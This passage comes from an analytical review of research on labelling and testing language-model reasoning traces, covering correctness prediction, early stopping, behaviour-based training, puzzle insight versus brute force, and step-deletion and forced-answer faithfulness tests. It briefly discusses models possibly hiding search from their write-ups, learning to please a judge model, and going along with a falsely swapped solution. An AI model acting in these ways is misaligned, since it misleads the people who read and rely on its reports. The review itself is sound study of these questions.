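Labels help predict whether a trace ends in a correct answer. In ReasonOps, Lee and colleagues trained a small network that saw only the sequence of labels in each trace. Given one correct and one wrong trace for the same problem, the network ranked the correct one higher about 70 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Counting sentences that begin with "wait" gave 60 per cent, and asking the model that wrote the trace to judge it gave 51 per cent. When the network saw only the labels from the first half of each trace, it still ranked the correct one higher 66 per cent of the time.

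The traces for each problem came from 12 different models, though. Some models are better than others, so a classifier can do well by recognising the stronger models' styles. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their label frequencies partly capture patterns specific to each model.

The relationship between labels and correctness also depends on the problem's difficulty. Lee and colleagues call labels such as Inferring "committal" and those such as Backtracking, Hypothesizing and Qualifying "reflective". On easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, the share of committal labels exceeded the share of reflective ones by 44 percentage points in correct traces but by only 7.5 in wrong ones. On hard problems, this gap didn't distinguish correct traces from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection harms performance on easy problems. But a model may write more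 reflective sentences because it is having trouble with the problem, in which case removing them wouldn't help.

In ThinkARM, Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 traces, using 75 features such as the share of each label and how often one label followed another. Traces were more often wrong when they contained a lot of Explore or went straight from Explore to Verify or Answer. They were more often right when Explore led to Monitor or Analyze. The researchers suggest that in successful traces, the model assesses a guess before testing it. That is plausible, but hard problems could also cause both long exploration and wrong answers.

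*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder method. It groups similar sentences and calculates how many in each group come from traces with a correct answer. This treats every sentence in a failed trace as part of the failure, so a good kind of sentence will get a low score if it mostly appears in hard problems.

### Recognising the model and stopping early

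Labels also help to identify which model wrote a trace. In ReasonOps, a classifier picked the right model out of 12 for 80 per cent of the traces, where chance would give 8 per cent. It used 8,000 features of the wording along with the labels, so the labels account for only part of this accuracy. Two of the 12 were Claude models, and since Anthropic returns summaries instead of raw traces, the classifier may have identified them by the style of the summaries.

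In ThinkARM, reasoning models with available traces spent between 9 and 14 per cent of their tokens on Explore when solving olympiad problems, compared with less than 3 per cent for ordinary language models. The figures for OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini were below 1 per cent, but OpenAI withholds their traces, so the researchers could label only the final responses. These figures therefore don't measure how much the two models explore while reasoning.

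The shares vary with the problems too. Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen-3-32B used 11 per cent of its tokens for Verify in the olympiad problems and 56 per cent in grade-school ones. A model can also learn another's mix of labels by training on its text. DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on text from R1, which has 671 billion, and the two have similar shares of most labels.

A third use of the labels is to save computing time. Reasoning models often reach the right answer early but keep writing, and sometimes change it to a wrong one. Belkhiter and colleagues count the steps of a chosen type, such as Verification, stop the trace when the count passes a limit, and prompt the model for its current best answer. They chose the type and the limit on training problems by comparing the tokens saved with the accuracy lost.

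In tests on finished traces, this cut the number of tokens by 20 to 50 per cent with a modest loss of accuracy. With this method, one small model used about 41 per cent fewer tokens on grade-school problems and got 80 per cent of the answers right. With an ordinary prompt that included an example of a brief answer, it saved about as many tokens but got 75 per cent right. For QwQ-32B, a larger model, prompts asking for brevity worked better than counting steps.

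The labels can serve all of these uses without describing the computation inside the model. For example, a stopping rule works if models tend to have an answer by the time they have written several sentences about checking, whether or not they are checking anything when they write them.

The name of a label can also suggest more than the labelled text contains. In ReasonOps, a judge model classified 1,294 passages labelled Backtracking. It classified 85 per cent as rechecking a single calculation or claim, and fewer than 2 per cent as abandoning the strategy.

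Lee and colleagues tested whether the ReasoningFlow links reflect which earlier steps the model depends on. They used a method from Bogdan and colleagues that hides one step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. In QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems, this measure predicted the links little better than a rule that connects each step to the steps just before it. The links may accurately describe the argument to a reader without showing which steps the model depended on. But the method is noisy over long distances, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the links or the measure is wrong.

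### Training on behaviours

Experiments that change a model's training can support stronger conclusions than correlations between labels and answers. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved by different amounts after the same training. They trained both by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after training Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

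Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that training could strengthen. They used GPT-4o-mini to label four behaviours:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller parts
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen showed more of all four behaviours than Llama did. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama continued to do little of either.

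To test whether the behaviours mattered, the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen combinations of them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen in reinforcement learning. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer.

The extra length of the examples couldn't explain the result, because Llama stayed at around 30 to 35 per cent both when the examples had no working and when the working was replaced with meaningless filler of the same length.

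One test trained Llama on traces that showed the four behaviours but always reached incorrect solutions. Llama did as well after this training as after training on correct examples. In this case, the kind of step mattered for later learning, apparently regardless of whether the examples were correct. Reinforcement learning could reward right answers later, provided the model had learned to try different possibilities and drop the ones that failed.

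Since these examples all came from Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematical text from the web. They used a language model to select one set of documents rich in the four behaviours and another with very few, and to rewrite both in the same format. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Llama caught up with Qwen after extra training on the rich set, but improved only a little after training on the other.

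Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a causal factor in a model's ability to improve. There is good evidence that training on text with such behaviours helps these small models improve at this game. The web experiment is especially useful because both versions of Llama saw the same amount of mathematics, although documents with a lot of backtracking may also differ from the others in other ways. The experiments don't show that each sentence labelled as verification checks anything, or that the model would get a particular answer wrong without it.

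### Training models to state the idea first

In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to insight, which they define as seeing in advance which "core techniques" a proof will need. They count three kinds of technique: constructing a new object, using a known theorem, and restating the problem in different terms. This definition is broad enough to include a proof that simply applies a standard theorem.

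Their argument for training on these techniques is that models are unlikely to choose them. If a model gives each of k techniques a probability below δ, it will write a proof that uses all of them with probability at most δ^k. With δ = 0.2 and four techniques, the limit is 1 in 625. But this limit applies to one particular proof. A theorem may have many proofs, and the chance of finding at least one can be much higher.

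The DeepInsightTheorem dataset contains about 100,000 problems with an average of 3.6 core techniques each. A language model read each finished proof and picked out the techniques. It then wrote an analysis as if an expert were seeing the problem for the first time, even though the model had already seen the proof. For example, an analysis might explain that some condition suggests constructing an auxiliary function.

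Training on this dataset alone didn't help. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 22 points out of 100 on three sets of competition problems, compared with 23 after ordinary training on theorems and proofs. Wang and colleagues then trained in three stages, first on plain proofs, then on proofs with a sketch, and finally on proofs with the sketch and core techniques. The average rose to 27. However, the staged training made nine passes through its data in total and the ordinary training made three, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

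A final round of reinforcement learning raised the average to 36. DeepSeek-R1 scored each attempt, with 30 per cent of the reward for the quality of the insight and the rest for logic, completeness and clarity. R1 was also one of the two judge models in the final evaluation, so the trained model might have learned to write proofs that R1 in particular scores highly. But the relative gain was about a third both by R1's scores alone and by the average of R1 and the other judge, o3-mini, so the improvement wasn't limited to R1's scores. People also checked a sample of the proofs. Still, both judges may favour certain kinds of writing, and some of the gain may have come from the extra training in this round rather than the reward for insight.

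Stating a technique first could help as the researchers intend, because once a theorem is named, the model can use it in everything that follows. But the model could also have learned to open with an impressive technique and then write the proof it would have written anyway. Higher proof scores are compatible with both explanations.

### When a label becomes the target

A judge model that rewards insight can assess only the text it is given. If it gives high marks to sentences that name a surprising technique, training will make such sentences more common, but the ideas may not improve. Guo and colleagues avoided rewarding individual reasoning steps because of this kind of risk. A model that learns by imitating reasoning traces can also pick up phrases that tend to receive these labels, even if it isn't deliberately trained on the labels.

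A model can also continue a behaviour after it stops writing the words that labellers use to identify it. Early in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment and stopped when it reached the target. It was still rejecting wrong answers, but a labeller who looked for written checks would have found fewer.

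## Do models solve puzzles by insight or by brute force?

Brainteasers are useful for studying this question because many can be solved either with a good idea or by working through the cases. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models hard puzzles from Braingle, a website whose users rate each puzzle's difficulty. One of the seven, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, also served as the judge model that labelled the solutions.

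The researchers took the 250 hardest mathematics puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles. Students from a college mathematics club read all of them, removed the ambiguous ones and wrote hints where Braingle had none. This left 242 mathematics and 236 logic puzzles, but most of the published percentages match a whole number of puzzles only if the total is 250. For example, 43 puzzles out of 250 is 17.2 per cent, but no whole number out of 242 rounds to that figure. The results therefore seem to include the puzzles that the students rejected.

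Besides o3, the models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and three smaller models that DeepSeek trained on text R1 had generated. V3 is not a reasoning model. Han and colleagues released their paper in May 2025, so all seven models are old.

Each model was tested with four prompts. The plain prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The strict prompt warned that the model would get no credit for unnecessary brute force, guess-and-check or code, or for steps it didn't justify. The other two were the plain and strict prompts with a hint added.

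With the plain prompt, o3 solved 79.6 per cent of the mathematics puzzles and 68.4 per cent of the logic puzzles. R1 solved 66.8 and 44.6 per cent, and the smallest model 17.2 and 4.0 per cent. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its running text gives higher ones for o3.)

### Creative and rudimentary steps

Han and colleagues call insightful steps "creative" and computational steps "rudimentary". A creative step contributes an innovative idea that reduces the problem or makes it much easier, such as by using an analogy or exploiting a constraint. A rudimentary step is routine, such as a straightforward calculation, trial and error, or a systematic search through all the options.

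The human solutions on Braingle averaged 2.0 creative and 4.4 rudimentary steps for mathematics, and 2.4 and 6.2 for logic. On the 30 hardest mathematics puzzles, o3's solutions averaged 2.0 creative and 5.7 rudimentary steps, almost the same as the human averages of 2.1 and 5.7 for those puzzles. o3's rudimentary count is higher than the human average for all the mathematics puzzles because hard puzzles take more routine work, for people as well as for o3.

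o3 and people differ across the whole mathematics set, where o3 averaged 1.9 creative and 6.3 rudimentary steps. Some of the difference may come from how much people write down, since half of the human answers have four sentences or fewer. In logic, o3 used slightly fewer steps of both kinds than people did.

Models that used more creative steps weren't necessarily more successful. On the hardest mathematics puzzles, the 26 V3 solutions counted averaged 4.0 creative steps, twice as many as o3's, but only 10 were correct, compared with 21 of 29 for o3.

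One wrong solution by a DeepSeek model shows how a step can be labelled creative. The puzzle asks for a number that isn't a palindrome but whose cube is, such as 2201, whose cube is 10,662,526,601. The model tried small numbers in order, then jumped to 26 and kept it as its answer even after calculating that 26³ is 17,576, which isn't a palindrome. When o3 broke this solution into steps, it labelled the jump creative because the model had relied on "recollection/intuition" instead of continuing the search. The jump departed from routine but didn't make the puzzle easier to solve.

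The share of creative steps also depends heavily on the judge. Han and colleagues had R1 label some of the same solutions:

| Solutions to the hardest mathematics puzzles | Judge | Creative | Rudimentary | Creative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | o3 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 27% |
| o3 | o3 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 26% |
| Human | R1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 50% |
| o3 | R1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 49% |

We can't say whether a quarter or a half of the steps are creative, but under both o3's and R1's labels, o3's solutions have about the same share of creative steps as the human ones. This is some reassurance about o3 labelling its own work, because if its labels were biased towards its own solutions, R1's labels should have shown a larger difference between the two sets of solutions.

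One puzzle on which the judges disagreed asks for an eight-digit prime made from the digits 11337799. Reversing the number must also give a prime, and every pair of neighbouring digits must be prime in either direction. Both judges labelled the observation that each 9 must be next to a 7 as creative. R1 also gave that label to ruling out two-digit primes such as 19, whose reversal, 91, is not prime, and to stating the final answer. Han and colleagues think R1 labels steps as creative because they make progress, even when they aren't original.

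In the same solution, o3 treated testing all the remaining eight-digit candidates as a single rudimentary step. The researchers wanted each step to be a key component of the solution, so they told the judge not to divide solutions too finely. They also left out a few solutions with excessive casework. As a result, the counts can't measure how much searching a solution contains.

The labels also can't show whether searching led to an idea. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the rule that turns the first number in each pair into the second, then apply it to 9304. The rule is to write the number in binary and count 1 for every 0 and 2 for every 1. Finding the rule is a creative step, and converting 9304 to binary is a rudimentary one. But a solver might try twenty other rules first, and a written solution that begins with the right rule leaves those attempts out. If a solution does include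 them, they are rudimentary by definition, even if they led the solver to the rule. In Kaplan and Simon's account of the chessboard puzzle, failed attempts supply the clue to a better representation. The labels would make that process look like a lot of routine work followed by one unrelated insight.

### How often the solutions used brute force

In a separate test, o3 labelled each whole solution as brute force or not. Han and colleagues define a brute-force solution as a simple, exhaustive search that explores possibilities until it finds an answer. The instructions given to o3 were broader. They also counted guess-and-check as brute force, though it needn't be exhaustive, and listed the use of code and calculations too large for a person as typical signs.

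These are the percentages of solutions that o3 labelled as brute force:

| Model | Maths, plain | Maths, strict | Maths, hint | Maths, both | Logic, plain | Logic, strict | Logic, hint | Logic, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B | 36.4 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 35.6 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 26.8 |
| R1-trained Qwen 14B | 37.6 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
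| R1-trained Llama 70B | 33.6 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.8 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 17.9 | 12.9 | 9.4 | 6.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models use less brute force. The table supports this for capability, since the three models with the lowest brute-force rates in mathematics also solved the most puzzles. Size predicts the rate less well. V3 is far larger than the three R1-trained models but has the highest rate in mathematics. In logic, the smallest model has a lower rate than V3 or the 14-billion-parameter model, but it solved so few puzzles that this is weak evidence of insight.

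People use brute force too. The judge gave that label to 13.2 per cent of the human mathematics solutions and 10.0 per cent of the human logic solutions. On mathematics puzzles with the plain prompt, only o3 used brute force in 9.5 per cent of cases, and only the human solution did in 7.5 per cent. With the strict prompt, these figures were 4.2 and 7.9 per cent, so o3 used brute force less often than people did. On logic puzzles with the plain prompt, o3 used it more often, at 17.9 per cent against 8.5 per cent for people on the same puzzles.

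These comparisons leave out empty responses, which o3 sometimes gave to the hardest puzzles. The human brute-force rate for mathematics falls from 13.2 to 11.0 per cent when restricted to the puzzles that o3 answered with the plain prompt. This suggests that the missing puzzles were more likely than average to need a search, so o3's brute-force rate may be a little too low.

Some puzzles are well suited to brute force. With the plain prompt, o3 used it on 36 per cent of puzzles about finding a special number and 26 per cent of those about rearranging arithmetic, but only 4 per cent of geometry and algebra puzzles. In one arithmetic puzzle, the solver has to add symbols to "3 4 5 = 90". The answer is 3/4 × 5!, which seems hard to find without trying a few possibilities. In one of the logic puzzles, four students each get a different grade, so there are only 24 possible arrangements and it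 is sensible to check them all.

### A changed solution or a changed write-up?

The strict prompt halved o3's brute-force rate in mathematics. Han and colleagues treat this as a change in how the model reasons, and illustrate it with a puzzle about Sandy and Sue. The puzzle's first two conditions imply that Sandy has 5/7 as much money as Sue. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount, and neither has more than a million dollars.

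With no warning against brute force, o3 derived the ratio and then wrote that "a direct check" gives 384,615 and 538,461. With the warning, it used algebra. If Sue's amount has n digits, starting with d and followed by the number R, then Sandy's amount is 10R + d, and the ratio gives

65R = d(5 × 10^(n−1) − 7)

The model then put n = 6 and d = 5 into the equation and got R = 38,461.

The second solution contains a real idea, but it doesn't show where n = 6 and d = 5 came from. Someone could find them by trying the possible lengths, or by already knowing the answer and working backwards. Similarly, the "direct check" in the first solution could be one calculation or hundreds of thousands. Han and colleagues interpret it as a check of every possible value, but o3's response doesn't contain the checks.

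OpenAI does not release o3's reasoning trace, so the judge could label only the write-up. If a model could lose all credit for using guess-and-check, it may leave that out of the write-up even when it searched that way beforehand. The drop from 13.0 to 6.3 per cent could come from less searching, less mention of searching, or both.

This also complicates the comparison between models. V3 has no separate trace, so its false starts appear in its response. R1 has one, and its responses so often gave only a final answer that the researchers left them out of the step counts. In another of their experiments, the printed response of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model includes its trace. If the brute-force judge was given responses in the same form, the comparison was between rough working from some models and finished write-ups from others. That could explain part of the gap between o3 or R1 and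 the rest, but measuring how much would require labelling the same kind of text for every model.

### What people checked

The students checked the puzzles, and the researchers sorted them into categories by hand. The researchers compared o3's verdicts on correctness with their own for 20 random examples of each model's output and found no mistakes. They also read 30 human solutions that o3 had divided into steps, and found that the steps were correct and led to the answer.

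None of this measures whether "creative", "rudimentary" or "brute force" was the right label. Han and colleagues discuss a few examples of the step labels, including R1's odd ones, but they don't report how often people agreed with the judge, or any second judge for the brute-force labels. They acknowledge that relying on o3 may have introduced bias.

Another of their experiments gives some reason for caution about the judge's labels. They showed models a correct human solution and a flawed one by o3, but presented the correct solution as the model's own mistake and the flawed one as correct. More than 60 per cent of the time, the models went along with the swap and explained the supposed errors in the correct solution. The brute-force judge is also given two solutions side by side, the model's response and the reference solution, and its prompt presents the response as a student's exam answer.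 A human check of about a hundred labels would show whether this arrangement affects the judge.

### A long clue with a short test

Han and colleagues also examined how o3 used the clues in one puzzle, Braingle's *Rex and Ralph*. The solver has to find a six-digit number that meets these conditions:

- All the digits are different.
- The digits add up to the number formed by the last two digits.
- The first two digits have the same sum as the last two.
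- Each of the three pairs of digits forms a prime number.

Another, much longer clue describes six rearrangements of the number, which the solver must add together. The first and last digits of the total must match the last two digits of the number, in either order.

The six rearrangements are the six rotations of the number. For 416723 they are 416723, 167234, 672341, 723416, 234167 and 341672. Each digit appears once in each column, from units to hundred-thousands, so every column adds up to the digit sum. The total is therefore 111,111 times the digit sum. The digits of 416723 add up to 23, and 23 × 111,111 = 2,555,553, which starts with 2 and ends with 3 as required. A digit sum of 29 would give 3,222,219, which fails because it starts with 3. The clue holds only when the two digits of the digit sum add up to less than 10.

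Braingle's solution uses this early. Six different digits add up to between 15 and 39, and their sum must be prime because it is also the last pair. That leaves 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37. The long clue rules out 19, 29 and 37, and the other clues then rule out 17 and 31. The digit sum is therefore 23, so the first pair must be 41 and the middle pair 67.

By contrast, o3 applied the long clue last. It wrote out all six rotations of 416723, added them and confirmed the first and last digits, without using the shortcut. Han and colleagues argue that this left o3 with a much larger list of candidates. But a solver who uses the other clues well is left with only four numbers: 416723, 476129, 830729 and 836129. The last three all have a digit sum of 29, so applying the long clue takes little work. Even a solver who misses the shortcut has at most four additions to carry out. The paper prints only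 the part of o3's solution that covers the final check, so it doesn't show how many candidates o3 considered before that.

Han and colleagues infer that o3 ranks clues by their length or complexity and saves the hardest-looking ones for last. One solution isn't enough to establish this, because the long clue also takes the most work to check for anyone who hasn't noticed the shortcut, and it makes sense to do easier checks first. o3 may also have used the clues in a different order from the one in its write-up. To test the explanation, researchers could pad a simple clue with extra words, or shorten the long one, and run the model many times on each version. If length matters, the padded clue should move towards the end even though checking it takes no more work.

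The example does show that o3's solution missed a useful idea. A hint might have supplied it, but Braingle's hint for this puzzle only explains terms such as "digital sum". That may be one reason hints helped o3 so little overall. They raised its accuracy in mathematics from 79.6 to 82.8 per cent with the plain prompt, and its accuracy on the 50 hardest puzzles stayed at 66 per cent.

### Do models "frequently" resort to exhaustive search?

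In their conclusion, Han and colleagues write that language models "frequently default to exhaustive search, especially on harder problems". That fairly describes the weaker models, whose solutions were brute force about a third of the time, but not o3, whose rates were between 6 and 18 per cent. In the abstract, they write more cautiously that models find creative solutions in many cases but still sometimes use brute force when a better method exists. The conference slides for *Creativity or Brute Force?* make a similar claim.

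There is little evidence that models use brute force more often on harder puzzles. In mathematics with the plain prompt, the puzzles that o3 solved by brute force had an average difficulty of 2.81 on Braingle's four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for the others. The largest gap for any model and prompt in mathematics was 0.08. In logic, the brute-forced puzzles were sometimes slightly easier than the others. But Han and colleagues used only the hardest puzzles on the site, so they had little range in difficulty with which to detect an effect.

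They also suggest that models use brute force when the creative solution is too hard for them, because the brute-force rate was higher on puzzles whose human solution the model couldn't summarise adequately. With the plain prompt in mathematics, only two of the seven models clearly showed this pattern. For o3, the rate was 10.0 per cent when its summary was inadequate and 12.9 per cent when it was adequate.

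### Newer models

Models have improved greatly at puzzles since then. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on pencil-and-paper logic puzzles. It found that o3 solved 3.0 per cent and that success rates rose sharply from November 2025, with the GPT-5 family and other reasoning models. But higher success rates could come from more efficient search as well as from better ideas.

*CREATE* (2026) examined the reasoning traces of open models on a task meant to measure creativity by asking for chains of connections between two things. The researchers identified strategies by hand and found a good deal of enumeration, with models going systematically through the known properties of one item. Models also sketched a path before filling in the details, and they tended to return to connections they had already considered, which made the search less effective.

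*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found nearly the opposite problem, in that most of the models it tested often gave inventive reasoning where a plain reading was enough. It compared riddles that need an inventive answer with versions that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8 per cent of the first kind right but only 30.1 per cent of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with 97.8 and 91.1 per cent. A model that has learned the trick from a familiar riddle may repeat it when the riddle has changed. A labeller who saw only the first kind of riddle could easily mistake a learned trick for insight.

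## How can one test whether a step mattered to the answer?

To find out whether a step mattered, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. They can delete the step, stop the model early and ask for an answer, let the model continue many times from just before and just after the step, or replace the step with one that has a different meaning. These tests often give different results for the same step because each compares the trace with a different alternative.

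### Deleting a step

The simplest test is to remove one step and give the model the question again with the remaining steps. If the answer changes, the step counts as necessary. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models on up to six tasks, treating each sentence as a step. They also gave each model the question with only one of its steps, and counted that step as sufficient if the model still gave its original answer.

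These are some of the results for judging whether a review is positive or negative, and for grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Maths: necessary | Maths: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| R1-trained Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
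| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write decorative steps. The main objection is that a model can repair a deleted step from the rest of the trace. Suppose a model adds up the games in the 128-player tournament one line at a time:

64 + 32 = 96
96 + 16 = 112
112 + 8 = 120
120 + 4 = 124
124 + 2 = 126
126 + 1 = 127

If we delete the third line, the fourth still begins with 120. If we delete the last line, the model only has to add 1 to 126. No single deletion is likely to change the answer, so the test would find no necessary steps, even if the model got every number by doing the addition on that line. The answer can therefore stay the same even when the model used the deleted step.

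Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most one of them, so the share of necessary steps should be at most 1/k. They argue that GPT-5.4's figure of 0.1 per cent would then require at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number for a short review. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to reduce the figure to zero, because one remains intact after any single deletion. Basu and Chakraborty also acknowledge that their estimates would be biased if a model detected the missing step and compensated for it. The True Thinking Score, from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), tests each step both with the surrounding steps intact and with them altered, which makes compensation harder.

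The high figures are doubtful for another reason. A review has only two possible labels, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6 per cent of the time when it saw the review and one step. Many of these prompts probably produced no readable answer, which would count as a change. The program that extracts the answers can greatly affect the figures. An early version gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73 per cent on sorting news by topic, and the corrected version gave 3.5 per cent.

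Basu and Chakraborty think reinforcement learning explains why some models depend on their steps. But the R1 models they tested are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They also put Grok-4's reasoning mode in the group without reinforcement learning because of how it behaved, although xAI has not said how it trained the model.

Their experiment with artificial reviews is more convincing. Across three models, deleting a step changed the answer 3 to 18 per cent of the time when a review contained one clear cue, and 28 to 35 per cent of the time when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". Deletion seems to detect a step's influence best when the rest of the prompt doesn't point to the same answer.

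A whole trace can also matter when no single step does. Kimi-K2.5 got 96 per cent of the mathematics problems right with written steps and 2 per cent without them, but deleting a single step almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding". Some of the gap may again come from unreadable answers, since Kimi scored only 3 per cent on the two-way review task when it answered directly. But the pattern could also arise in a model that uses everything it writes, as the tournament sum shows.

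### Asking for the answer early

Researchers can stop later steps from repairing earlier ones by cutting the trace after a given sentence. They then add the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the forced answer changes along the trace.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found that the forced answer of a small model, Qwen3-4B, changed in only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The forced answer changed at some point in about 80 per cent of problems with numerical answers, 41 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 2 per cent of tasks that involved choosing a software tool, so "decide early" describes the tool choices well but not the numerical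 problems.

Many of the changes were also brief. In the numerical problems, the forced answer changed about seven times per trace, but less than twice when Datta and colleagues counted only answers that held for several sentences. A single change after a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence mattered.

Text after the last switch may still be useful. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but the same check might have caught a mistake in another run. Datta and colleagues trained a stopping rule that saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent. This suggests that the later text rarely corrects a wrong answer, at least on these tasks.

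Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through a trace. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. The other was a judge model that assessed whether the trace so far had settled on an answer. They studied the full-size R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B.

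On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the judge couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference in slope between the probe's accuracy and the judge's over the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The two sets differed less for GPT-OSS, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

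Reasoning has been called "performative" when a model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided. But an answer that is predictable early can still change. In one R1 trace about the output of a line of Python code, a probe predicted, with 90 per cent confidence, the answer that would be right for Python 2. The model then identified the question as one about Python 3, and both the trace and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

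Boppana and colleagues also had the judge label backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. On the recall questions, these made up 2.0 per cent of steps in the R1 traces where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent in the rest. But they didn't reliably occur near changes in the probe's confidence. These labels give some information about whether the model was uncertain during a trace, but don't locate the step at which its answer changed.

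### Looking for the point where the answer is fixed

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to look for a single decisive sentence. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. After each sentence, they measured the probability of the model's preferred answer, and they called the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". In traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

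Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with it. Confidence therefore rose in every trace they analysed, though not necessarily in one step. This selection would also have removed many of the easiest questions, which may help explain why they found that the position of the boundary depended mainly on the model, while Boppana and colleagues found large differences between easy and hard questions.

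When forced to answer before the boundary, the model sometimes gave a confident guess that it later abandoned. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. This looks like trial and error, though the model might never have written down a forced guess if it had continued undisturbed.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters by altering some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20 per cent of its numbers, the model gave its original answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they kept the whole trace and altered 20 per cent of the numbers after the boundary, the model gave its original answer in 95 per cent of runs. When they altered half of the numbers instead, the share fell to 27 per cent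 in the first case and 72 per cent in the second.

The comparison is biased towards Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later text has little or no effect, because in the second condition the model could still read all the correct numbers before the boundary and use them to repair the damage. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an answer is itself an intervention, and that the later text may have functions their test can't detect.

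Forced answers can also miss a step that matters a great deal. Bogdan and colleagues describe a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the trace heads towards an answer of 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model starts to convert the number to decimal. It eventually gets 419,430 and uses that to reach 19.

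If the model is forced to answer right after the thirteenth sentence, it is still wrong because it hasn't done the conversion yet. But if it can continue, it is now much more likely to reach 19. A test of this sentence therefore has to include the reasoning that the sentence leads to.

### Resampling before and after a step

Resampling does this by letting the model finish. Researchers run rollouts from just before and just after the step to estimate its advantage, the change in the probability of a chosen outcome. If s is the question plus everything written so far, and a is the next step, then

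A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s ends in the chosen outcome, and Q(s, a) is the same probability for a rollout that starts after the model has added a.

The share of rollouts that end in the outcome estimates each probability. With N rollouts and a true probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). Du and colleagues use 50 rollouts at each point, so when p is near one half, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. The difference between two such independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.10.

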